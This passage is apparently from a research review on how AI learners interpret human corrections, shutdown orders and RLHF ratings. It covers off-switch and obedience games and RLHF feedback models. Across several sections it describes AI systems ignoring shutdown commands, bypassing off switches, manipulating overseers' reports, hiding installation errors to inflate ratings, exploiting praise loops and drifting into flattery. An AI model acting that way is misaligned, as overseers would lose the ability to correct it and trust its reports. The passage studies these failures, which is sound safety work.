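The theory is about people, and its application to oversight is only an analogy. In this analogy, ability is how good a learner's answers are without extra care, quality is how readily a marker rewards good work, and effort is how hard the learner works at what the marker asks for. A learner that is sure its answers are excellent receives low marks, which it deserves. It concludes that the marker seldom rewards good work, so it puts in less effort and earns even lower marks. When a learner blames the overseer for a single correction, as the kitchen robot did, the blame depends on what the learner already believed. Here the learner's own behaviour also produces new evidence against the marker.

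The analogy fits best for an agent that learns over many rounds and decides for itself how much attention each overseer deserves. It fits less well for a robot that wants to find out what its overseer values, because that robot isn't simply trying to maximise its marks, and for some systems that can't choose how much effort they make. Heidhues and colleagues also show that an overconfident person may give up a good task for a worse one, because his pessimism about the task eventually outweighs his high opinion of himself. By analogy, an agent that can choose its advisers might drop an honest one.

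*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium directly to language models. In their theory, a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with a user, receives approval, and takes the approval as a sign that agreeing was correct. Depending on the rewards, it either settles into flattery or alternates between flattery and honesty. They report that models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, behaved as the theory predicts. These results are stronger evidence for the theory's predictions about behaviour than for its account of the models' beliefs, since other causes could produce the same behaviour.

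### Tests on people

The strongest support for self-defeating learning comes from Götte and Kozakiewicz's *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2022). They gave 171 men an intelligence test and asked how they thought they ranked. The 79 who overrated themselves did so by about 30 percentile points on average. In each of six rounds, participants then had four guesses at a hidden number between −10 and 10. Their payoff rose with their true rank, the hidden number and the accuracy of the guess, so a man who overrated his rank would blame a low payoff on a low number. In half the rounds, the feedback after each guess reflected that guess. In the other half, it always reflected the first guess, so later feedback added no new information.

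When feedback reflected their latest guess, overconfident participants moved further from the hidden number. On average, their second guess was 3.7 below it, their third 4.2 below and their fourth 4.5 below. In the other rounds, the gap narrowed from 3.1 to 2.7. Underconfident participants corrected themselves, as the theory predicts, going from 3.1 above the number on the second guess to 1.6 above on the fourth.

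The effect on overconfident participants was about 40% smaller than predicted, mainly because many of them revised their opinion of themselves. Their average overconfidence fell from 29 to 17 percentile points over the experiment. Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran a version with 155 men in which the payoff depended on a stranger's rank. Those who overrated the stranger made final guesses 1.1 closer to the truth than those who overrated themselves. Some drift remained, so pride isn't necessary for the loop, though it does strengthen it.

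The experiment closest to the oversight analogy found no such drift. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) gave 189 people five short reasoning tests, graded by a computer that accepted only half of their correct answers. Participants knew that it rejected a fixed share, but not how large. After each test, they bid for a chance to take another one with accurate marking. The researchers used the bids to infer how many answers each person expected to get right, then divided the person's marks by that number to estimate how harsh the person thought the marker was.

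By this measure, overconfident people thought after the first test that the marker accepted 31% of correct answers, while the others thought it accepted 76%. After the fifth test the figures were 31% and 72%. So overconfident people did judge the marker too harsh, but contrary to the theory's prediction, they didn't come to think it harsher over time. Part of the initial difference also comes from the measure itself, since anyone who expects too many right answers will seem to think the marker harsh. And if participants made much the same effort throughout, the loop would have had little effect.

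The manager's equation comes from *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023), which tested the theory in a longer experiment. 128 people took an intelligence test, and their rank set their ability in the equation. Özyılmaz classed 42 of them as overconfident in a strict sense, because they gave zero probability to their true rank or any lower one. Everyone then managed a project for 1,000 periods, with a calculator that did the Bayesian arithmetic for them. One group received feedback that depended on their own investments. The other group's feedback was always based on an investment of 100, although their own choices still determined their pay.

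By the last decision, overconfident people were underinvesting by about 10 points compared with everyone else, as predicted. But feedback on their own choices did not make this significantly worse, although the theory predicts a sizeable difference. For example, the manager in the table would end up believing the quality was 20 if his feedback came from his own effort, but 33 if it came from an effort of 100. In a larger sample of 210 people that Özyılmaz presented later that year, overconfident people with feedback on their own choices were investing 13 points less than the other overconfident group halfway through. By the last decision, the gap had shrunk to 3 points and was no longer significant.

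The most likely explanation is again that people changed their minds about themselves. In the smaller sample, 22% of the overconfident people eventually gave some probability to their true rank, although they had earlier given it none. Bayes' rule never allows this change, so they could make it only by departing from the rule. A machine that applied the rule exactly could not correct itself this way, so the experiments may understate the danger for such a machine. Departing from the rule did not always help, since 13% of the people who had initially allowed for their true rank had ruled it out by the end.

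### What breaks the loop

In some situations the false belief does no harm. If output depends only on effort and on the sum of the manager's and a teammate's abilities, a manager who overrates himself will underrate the teammate by the same amount, so he gets the total right and chooses the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that overconfident people are certain to end up acting optimally only if their ability and the unknown fact (here, the teammate's ability) affect long-run behaviour through a single combined quantity, such as this sum.

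In other cases, the learner has to both doubt its own ability and vary what it does. Suppose the manager has settled at an effort of 20 and begins to suspect that his ability is 20 and the quality 50. This hypothesis and his old one both predict an output of 1800 at that effort, so further reports there can't help him choose between them. If he raises his effort to 50 once, the old hypothesis predicts 1350 and the new one 2250, and he can tell from the report which is right.

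Varying his effort isn't enough to correct the manager's mistake if he has no doubt about his ability. The first two reports in the table were already enough to work out his true ability. Before subtracting the cost of effort, output was 3500 at an effort of 50 and 2346 at an effort of 26.9. Dividing the difference in output by the difference in effort gives a quality of 50, so his ability must be 20. A manager who is certain that his ability is 80 can't accept this, and with real, noisy reports he could attribute the mismatch to chance.

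Watching for surprises can expose a wrong belief only early on. The manager's output differed from what he expected by 3000 at first, but by only 40 in the fourth report. Heidhues and colleagues show that once a person's beliefs have settled, even an infinite record of results will match his expectations, because he no longer varies his actions enough to expose the mistake.

Better feedback can also help. In the master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) proves for a related kind of equilibrium that more informative feedback leaves fewer outcomes in which a mistaken belief can sustain itself. In the oversight analogy, the marker could grade work whose quality the learner already knows, just as the kitchen robot's overseer could approve of a washed glass.

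A learner can't be relied on to run the necessary experiment itself, even if it plans far ahead. For equations like the manager's, Heidhues and colleagues prove that a patient person ends up with the same false belief as a short-sighted one. As he grows surer of the quality, he sees less to gain from trying a different level of effort. An overseer who suspects such a loop may therefore have to insist on the experiment, and the learner must be able to conclude from the result that it was wrong about itself.

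## Orders and shutdown commands as evidence in assistance games

An overseer can insist on an experiment only if the learner does as she says. In an assistance game, the learner tries to maximize her reward function and has no separate duty to obey. It treats an order, including an order to switch off, as evidence about what she wants, so its model of her determines how much weight it gives the order.

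### When a robot should let itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest case. A robot is considering an action that might help or harm its overseer. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

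If the overseer always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she will stop the robot only when the action would do harm. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to compare her judgement with its own. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or −1 to her. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the action being worth 1, and q the probability that she decides correctly. Acting at once is worth 2p − 1 on average, and waiting for her decision is worth p + q − 1. A robot that leans towards acting should therefore wait only if q is greater than p, meaning it trusts her judgement more than its own.

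In this example, an overseer with β = 2 decides correctly 88% of the time. A robot that is 80% sure the action is right waits for her decision, but one that is 95% sure does not. If she ordered the second robot to switch off anyway, its confidence would fall only to 72%. Her one honest signal would be too weak to stop it favouring the action, as in the block-building game, where one signal was also too weak to overturn what the learner already believed.

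Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(she overrules it)

The slope is how fast her chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, so it measures how well informed her decision is. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The robot should wait when the result is positive, which requires the robot to be uncertain enough and her judgement to be good enough. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool meets neither condition, so it should not offer the child an off switch.

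A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. But such a robot is less useful to the overseer, and the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### What a robot can gain by disobeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the question to a long series of orders. In each round, the overseer orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only the overseer knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

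They proved that, in every round, a robot that has the right model and averages over everything it still believes possible does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better overall unless its overseer is perfectly rational, because her earlier orders help it recognise her mistakes. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are right. It has more to gain from an overseer who makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn from her.

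This guarantee depends on assuming the right β, but Milli and colleagues found that a cruder robot, which uses maximum likelihood, acts the same way whatever β it assumes. It ignores its prior and picks the weights that make her orders most probable, and a different β only rescales those weights. In the first worked example of a correction, this robot would have switched to option A after a single correction, whether it assumed β = 2 or β = 0.5.

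The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys the overseer's first order whenever any robot that infers weights in this way would. This includes first orders given by mistake, even when a robot with a good prior would have caught the mistake. The maximum-likelihood robot is insensitive to β, but this does not protect it from the overseer's systematic errors, such as short-sightedness.

### Orders that fit no hypothesis

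In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacked some of those features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with exactly the relevant features, and still eventually gained as much as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

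An invented example shows why missing features make a robot disobedient. A delivery robot can take a route of 1, 2 or 4 kilometres, and its model includes only distance. Its overseer always orders the 2-kilometre route because the other two pass a school. No weight on distance makes the middle route best, because a preference for short routes favours the shortest and a preference for long routes favours the longest. A maximum-likelihood robot therefore infers that she slightly prefers short routes and chooses with a great deal of random error. Under this explanation she would order the middle route only 35% of the time, but it is the best fit the model allows. The robot therefore takes the 1-kilometre route however often she repeats the order. Adding a feature for passing the school would let it explain her orders and obey them.

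Milli and colleagues propose a test for this kind of mistake. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass, because it obeys any first order that some set of weights would make best. The delivery robot would fail on its first order. A robot that fails too often is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

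However, passing shows only that some weights explain each order, and those weights may be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. The overseer keeps ordering the better action, and the robot's model appears to predict her orders perfectly. After the test, the robot performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore every later shutdown command.

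### An error in the reward function

Carey mainly argues that the theorems about deference assume an error-free robot, although an off switch exists for cases where something has gone wrong. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of all overseers and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which turns the −50 into 54.

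The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is best for both kinds of overseer. If an overseer orders the safe action, the robot can only conclude that she made a mistake, and since both kinds would make mistakes equally often, it learns nothing about which kind she is. It learns nothing from a shutdown command for the same reason. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot meets an overseer who stands to lose 50. These cases lower the average payoff across all cases by 2.5, while nobody can gain more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good overall, whatever orders people give.

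Carey shows that a hard-wired off switch would help. The overseer could order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeyed, which would give an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky action without passing the switch, it will do so, because it expects her to press the switch by mistake now and then.

One reply is that the faulty robot disobeys only because it is certain of its reward function. Suppose it gave the correct version a probability of 1%, and that its overseer orders the worse action one time in 200. After a single order for the safe action, the robot's probability that the risky action would leave her 50 worse off would rise from 0.5% to 50%, so it would obey.

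Carey accepts that a robot uncertain about everything that might matter would defer, but objects that no machine can reason over every possible world and set of values, so a real one must use shortcuts, any of which may contain an error. A 1% doubt is enough here because the robot assigns it to exactly the right alternative. The robot that confused two actions had no hypothesis in which they differed, so no amount of doubt among its hypotheses would have helped. Carey would rather have a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown commands whatever the rest of the system concludes. The robot must also have no incentive to disable or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

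### Errors about what the overseer reports and sees

The sign error was in the robot's account of what people value. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reworks the argument in a more general model and includes an example in which a wrong feedback model is enough by itself. An overseer wants one of three options and reports which. The robot can manipulate her before she reports, and it gains slightly from this if it then interprets her report correctly. In one model of her, manipulation shifts her report to the next option on the list, while in the other her report stays accurate.

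A robot that thinks the first model is more likely manipulates her and then corrects her report for the shift. If her report was accurate all along, this correction leads the robot to the wrong choice, and its expected score is −2/3, compared with 0 for shutting down. If it had left her alone and done as she said, it would have scored 2/3 under either model.

Carey and Everitt also prove that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. The robot must be able to work out the human's values from what it observes, its decision to shut down must take effect, and it must know everything she knows when she makes her request. She must also never needlessly ask it to shut down.

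The condition about her knowledge is hard to meet, because people and machines usually see different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. The overseer knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has written. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

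| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the overseer's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes gives the overseer no chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly her goals.

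Giving the overseer more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new types of code, the assistant asks about both types if the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, but about only one type if she sees the full number. She still can't see the type of code, so she must answer by version alone. When she sees the full number, the answers that suit one type would do worse for the other than running the code without asking.

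In these examples, the overseer benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, so avoiding shutdown to maximise it could still be a concern. An assistant that misjudges what the overseer knows could also discount a well-informed order as ignorant.

### When the learner has nothing left to ask

A learner that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it is sure. AI safety writers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of it in which a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide alone. Similarly, the robot in the repeated game gradually obeys less as it learns more.

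The overseer loses little if the learner is sure because it is right, but Berk's result shows that a learner can become just as sure when all its hypotheses are wrong. In the simple off-switch example, such a robot's confidence p approaches 100% while the overseer's reliability q stays at 88%. More evidence then makes the robot less willing to be corrected, and it has no internal sign that its certainty is unjustified.

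*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a reason to obey that might remain even when an agent is certain about what people want. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would probably care whether it blocks an order that expresses them, so it has a reason to comply beyond any information the order provides about the task. In an assistance game, this would require the overseer's reward function to include being obeyed and the learner to have learned that part correctly. It offers no protection against a learner that is badly confused about what people want.

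### Learned models of the overseer

Most of these results model the overseer with a simple formula. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an assistant with a model of people learned partly from data. The assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being shown the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. One neural network predicts both the plan and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to choose its own actions.

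The researchers compared several models of the player. One used reinforcement learning to approximate a Boltzmann-rational player. Another imitated recordings of five people, and a third combined imitation with planning. Cross-entropy measures how badly each model predicted real players' actions, so lower is better.

| Player | Cross-entropy | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
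| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann-style model was far too competent and predicted people badly. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated players it had not trained with. The assistants trained with a player model that combined imitation and planning seemed to do best, which suggests that they can tolerate some error in their model of the player.

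They then tested one of these assistants with 16 people. It significantly reduced the number of building actions people needed, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained only by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The tested assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

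This is good evidence that a learned model of people can make honest corrections more effective. It does not answer Carey's objection, because the assistant's reward function was correct by design, adding a point for every correct block and subtracting one for every wrong block. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, and the study did not test shutdown commands.

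*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) removes the need for a feedback model at the start. The assistant sees the human's action and, after each round, the reward, so it can learn by trial and error how to respond to each action. Over many rounds, the human and assistant earn an average reward of at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers think are different turn out to be the same.

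An assistant that observes the true reward can discover that it has misread an order, because the reward will be lower than it expected. But the guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm from the paper, and a machine can't directly observe a real overseer's reward. The overseer would have to report it, and the assistant would need a feedback model to interpret her report.

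## Ratings and comparisons in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on reports of this kind. People called raters judge a model's behaviour, and a training algorithm turns their judgements into a reward for the model to maximise. Every version of RLHF has a feedback model, because some rule has to convert a judgement into a reward, but descriptions of RLHF seldom mention it.

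### Praise as payment or as comment

Under the simplest rule, the learner treats praise as points. A trainer watches a robot or a game character and signals "good" or "bad" after each action, and the learner tries to collect as much praise as it can in the long run. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked whether people give praise that suits such a learner or use it to comment that the last action was right.

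Their participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. A dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right corner by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four squares are a garden, which it should avoid.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for every correct step and takes away 1 for every wrong one. A dog that goes straight to the house earns 4 points. It could also walk up twice and right once, cut down through the garden, and step out onto the starting square. Four of those six steps are correct, including the step out of the garden, so each loop earns 2 points. A dog that takes the points as comments on its steps learns the route to the house, but one that wants points should keep going round the loop.

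In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 isolated moves on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats). On average, their feedback made the loop worth 1.20 points. Only one participant's feedback suited a dog trying to maximise it. Many people praised any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by pacing back and forth.

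A follow-up by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalyses the same data. It finds that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one profitable loop, even by their own judgement of how much scolding a dog would put up with for a given amount of praise. It also reports three new experiments, with 180 people each, in which the learner responded to feedback. Some learners treated the feedback as comments on their actions, and others treated it as reward to maximise.

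People taught the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as comments. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but many then collected praise for walking along it and never went into the house. A simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished mistakes, could teach every learner, so the task was not too hard for the reward-maximising ones.

The participants could see the dog going back and forth, yet they did not cut the praise it was exploiting. In two of the three experiments, some of the reward-maximising learners received slightly more praise than others. Honest feedback entrenched the behaviour, because the trainer sincerely praised each correct step towards the house and that praise made the loop more attractive.

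People reduce their praise once a learner has mastered a task. When 41 people trained a dog programmed to behave perfectly for seven days in a row, the value of the loop fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. But a learner stuck in a loop never masters the task. The results were much the same when the learner was a virtual child. *Punishment*, a later study, found that people expect a punishment that carries a message but causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that does cause a loss.

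### Praise that depends on past behaviour

A learner that treats praise as a comment on its last action can still misread it, because people also consider what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a similar task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, it took the same route in all three conditions, avoiding the forbidden squares but going farther than necessary.

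On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Whether people praised or blamed the dog for the same step depended on whether it was an improvement.

A learner that expects a fixed verdict on each action will draw false conclusions from such feedback. If its trainer stops praising a good action because it has become routine, the learner may conclude that the action is no longer good. MacGlashan and colleagues describe one of their robot tests in which this made TAMER, an earlier algorithm that assumes fixed verdicts, unlearn correct behavior.

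They propose a different feedback model, in which people report an action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner now does

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 5 and gets praise while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage drops to −5 and it gets blame once the learner nearly always takes the best one. The best action's advantage falls from 10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why praise fades.

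MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely in proportion to the praise it receives and less likely in proportion to the blame. If the feedback equals the advantage, the learner's behaviour settles at a point where no small change would improve it. The team used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours.

The experiment with the dogs only partly supports the model. A dog that always takes the alright route has an advantage of zero, because it is doing what it usually does, but people gave it −18.3. A dog that had slipped from good to alright should have scored lower than the consistent dog, but it did not. People seem to judge both the improvement and the action itself.

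Silence has no effect on the learner in COACH, but it can carry information. In Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, trainers in 125 of 227 sessions usually praised right actions and stayed silent after most wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly just punished mistakes, and in 3 they seldom responded.

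Suppose a trainer praises 90% of right actions, punishes 10% of wrong ones and otherwise says nothing. Silence is then nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so a learner that was 50% sure it had acted correctly should drop to 10%. If the learner assumes the reverse, that the trainer praises 10% of right actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, it rises to 90%. Under the same mistaken assumption, a learner that was 90% sure a wrong action was right would become 99% sure after a single silence that the trainer meant as disapproval.

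Loftin and colleagues built one algorithm that is given the trainer's habits and another that infers them during training. Both needed less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a number to maximise.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

Developers of language models mostly ask raters to compare two answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Raters judge every pair they are shown, so the learner doesn't have to interpret silence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual procedure. A language model first learns to imitate good answers written by people. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting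 too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Boltzmann model with a choice set of two and β fixed at 1. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from preferences. If raters prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, the reward model learns to score the preferred answer 2 points higher.

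When a rater compares two answers, only the gap between the answers' scores matters. A rater who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers therefore gives the same evidence as one who picks the better of two good answers, and neither choice shows whether the preferred answer was acceptable.

The formula also assumes that all raters want the same thing. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The formula fits this with a gap of 0.4 in favour of short answers, as if everyone had a mild preference for them, although nobody does. A language model that maximises this reward will give everyone short answers. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that give each rater a separate β, let β vary with the subject, or learn a different reward function for each person. They point out that a developer must first decide whose preferences the model should learn,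 which more data can't settle.

Even with a single rater, the formula does not specify what she is comparing. She may be judging the quality of the decisions rather than their results, or she may not know what the results were.

### Judging decisions by regret

Outside language models, raters often compare short clips of a robot or a simulated character. The usual algorithm assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

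regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best total possible from its end)

In an invented example, total reward and regret rank two clips in opposite orders. A delivery robot loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. In one clip it starts far away and makes three moves straight towards the destination. It doesn't arrive within the clip, so its total is −3, but it wasted no moves, so its regret is 0. In the other clip it starts next to the destination, moves away, comes back and then arrives. Its total is 7, but it wasted two moves, so its regret is 2.

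A rater who judges by regret, with β = 1, prefers the first clip 88% of the time. An algorithm that models her as adding up rewards can fit this preference only by treating arrival at the destination as bad. If it is given the penalty for a move, it estimates that arriving is worth −2 points instead of 10.

Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes regret can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, while an algorithm that assumes total reward can't always do so. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better, and using it to learn reward functions from those preferences led to behaviour that suited people better.

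The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run to completion, because the best possible total is then the same for both clips and cancels out. Comparisons between two complete answers to one question usually meet these conditions, so the mistake is probably less dangerous for ordinary chatbots. It could matter more for AI agents if raters compare fragments of long tasks.

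A developer can also try to change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the study that trained people in a particular model of preferences, also tested rewording the question and showing people the quantities that the model uses. All three approaches had significant effects, but showing people the quantities is hard in practice because calculating them requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Training and rewording don't have this problem, and they leave what people want unchanged.

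### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

An AI agent may read web pages, run commands and edit files that its rater never looks at. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened and honestly rates what she believes happened. Her ratings may therefore be wrong about the agent's behaviour.

The standard formula assumes that her choice between two episodes depends on their true values, G(s) and G(s′), where s and s′ stand for everything that happened in each. Lang and colleagues replace these with the values she expects, given what she saw:

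expected value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summing over every episode s she considers possible

Here o is what the rater saw, and B(s | o) is how likely she thinks it is that s happened. If a developer uses the standard formula when the rater judges this way, RLHF provably learns to maximise how good the behaviour looks to her, even with unlimited comparisons.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The values below are invented, with a working installation worth 1 and a failed one worth −1. The rater takes a log with no errors to mean an 80% chance that the installation worked, so she values that log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

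| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked, with a short log | 1 | No errors | 0.6 |
| It worked, with a long log that proves it | 0.8 | Proof of success | 0.8 |
| It failed, and the error is visible | −1 | An error | −1 |
| It failed, and the error is hidden | −1 | No errors | 0.6 |

The reward model learns the last column. When the installation fails, the assistant gains 1.6 points by hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the behaviour looks better than it is. When the installation works, the assistant gains 0.2 points by producing a long log, although a short one would have been better for the rater. They call this overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any behaviour that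 ranks highest under RLHF but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults.

A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, because she would learn to distrust a clean log. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. There is also evidence of the problem outside toy examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs properly into overestimating the models' performance.

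### Modelling what the rater believes

To fix this, Lang and colleagues propose including the rater's beliefs in the feedback model. In the example, her choices show that she values a clean log 1.6 points above a visible error. If the developer knows that she takes a clean log to mean an 80% chance of success, they can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to get the correct gap of 2 points between success and failure. The algorithm has access to the full record, so it can then score a hidden failure as a failure.

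A rough estimate of her beliefs may be enough to stop the deception but not the overjustification. If the developer thinks a clean log convinces her completely, the estimated gap is 1.6. Hiding an error still gains nothing, but she values the long log 1.8 points above a visible error, so the algorithm wrongly ranks long logs above short ones.

Sometimes even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs isn't enough. If every failure looked exactly like a success, she would give both the same rating, and a learner couldn't tell from her ratings how much worse failure is. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined. It disappears in some situations, but in others it is large enough to allow very bad behaviour. Their small experiments suggest that modelling the rater's limited view can improve results.

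Lang and Forré try to make the repair more practical. Nobody really assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, so they describe an episode by its features, such as whether the program works:

rating = Σ (how strongly she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it)

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only between the ball and the camera, because they thought it had succeeded. An algorithm with accurate information about the raters' beliefs could have attributed their approval to grasping the ball instead of to blocking the view.

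The algorithm can recover the value of every feature only if the rater's beliefs about the features vary separately across episodes. For example, if she always assumes that confident answers are correct, her ratings can't show whether she values confidence or correctness.

The model of the rater's beliefs doesn't have to use the same features as she does. Lang and Forré prove that the model is sufficient if it leaves no ambiguity and a linear formula can translate its features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, since these may include most of the concepts people use. This is only a proposal, and a mistake in the belief model would be another kind of misspecification. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here, because ratings alone can't reveal both what the rater believes and what she wants.

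### More labels or a better feedback model

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. More labels from the same raters don't reduce the error caused by a wrong formula, because the reward model, like Berk's learner, converges to the best fit that formula allows.

Suppose that raters value accuracy at 1 point and friendliness at 0.5. They notice tone easily, so their β for friendliness is 2, but they check facts hastily, so their β for accuracy is 0.5. When two answers differ only in accuracy, they prefer the accurate one 62% of the time. When two answers differ only in tone, they prefer the friendly one 73% of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both qualities therefore assigns 0.5 points to accuracy and 1 to friendliness, reversing the raters' priorities.

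With few comparisons, the reward model may avoid this error by chance. If a developer collects 20 comparisons of each kind, there is about an 18% chance that the reward model will rank accuracy first. With 100 of each, the chance is 4%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in ten million. The extra labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong answer, even though every rater is sincere.

Testing the reward model on more choices by the same raters would not reveal the problem, because hurried raters would again prefer a friendly, inaccurate answer to a blunt, accurate one. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model can predict held-back comparisons well and still lead to poor results once a language model starts to maximise the predicted reward.

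That maximisation can turn a modest error into a large one. Under the usual training objective, the odds between two answers end up as

final odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. Suppose the language model is at first equally likely to give the friendly, inaccurate answer and the blunt, accurate one. The reward model puts the friendly one 0.5 points ahead, when it should be 0.5 behind. With τ = 0.5, the language model ends up giving the inaccurate answer 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it does so 99% of the time. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also finds in an economic model that RLHF can amplify errors in a learned reward.

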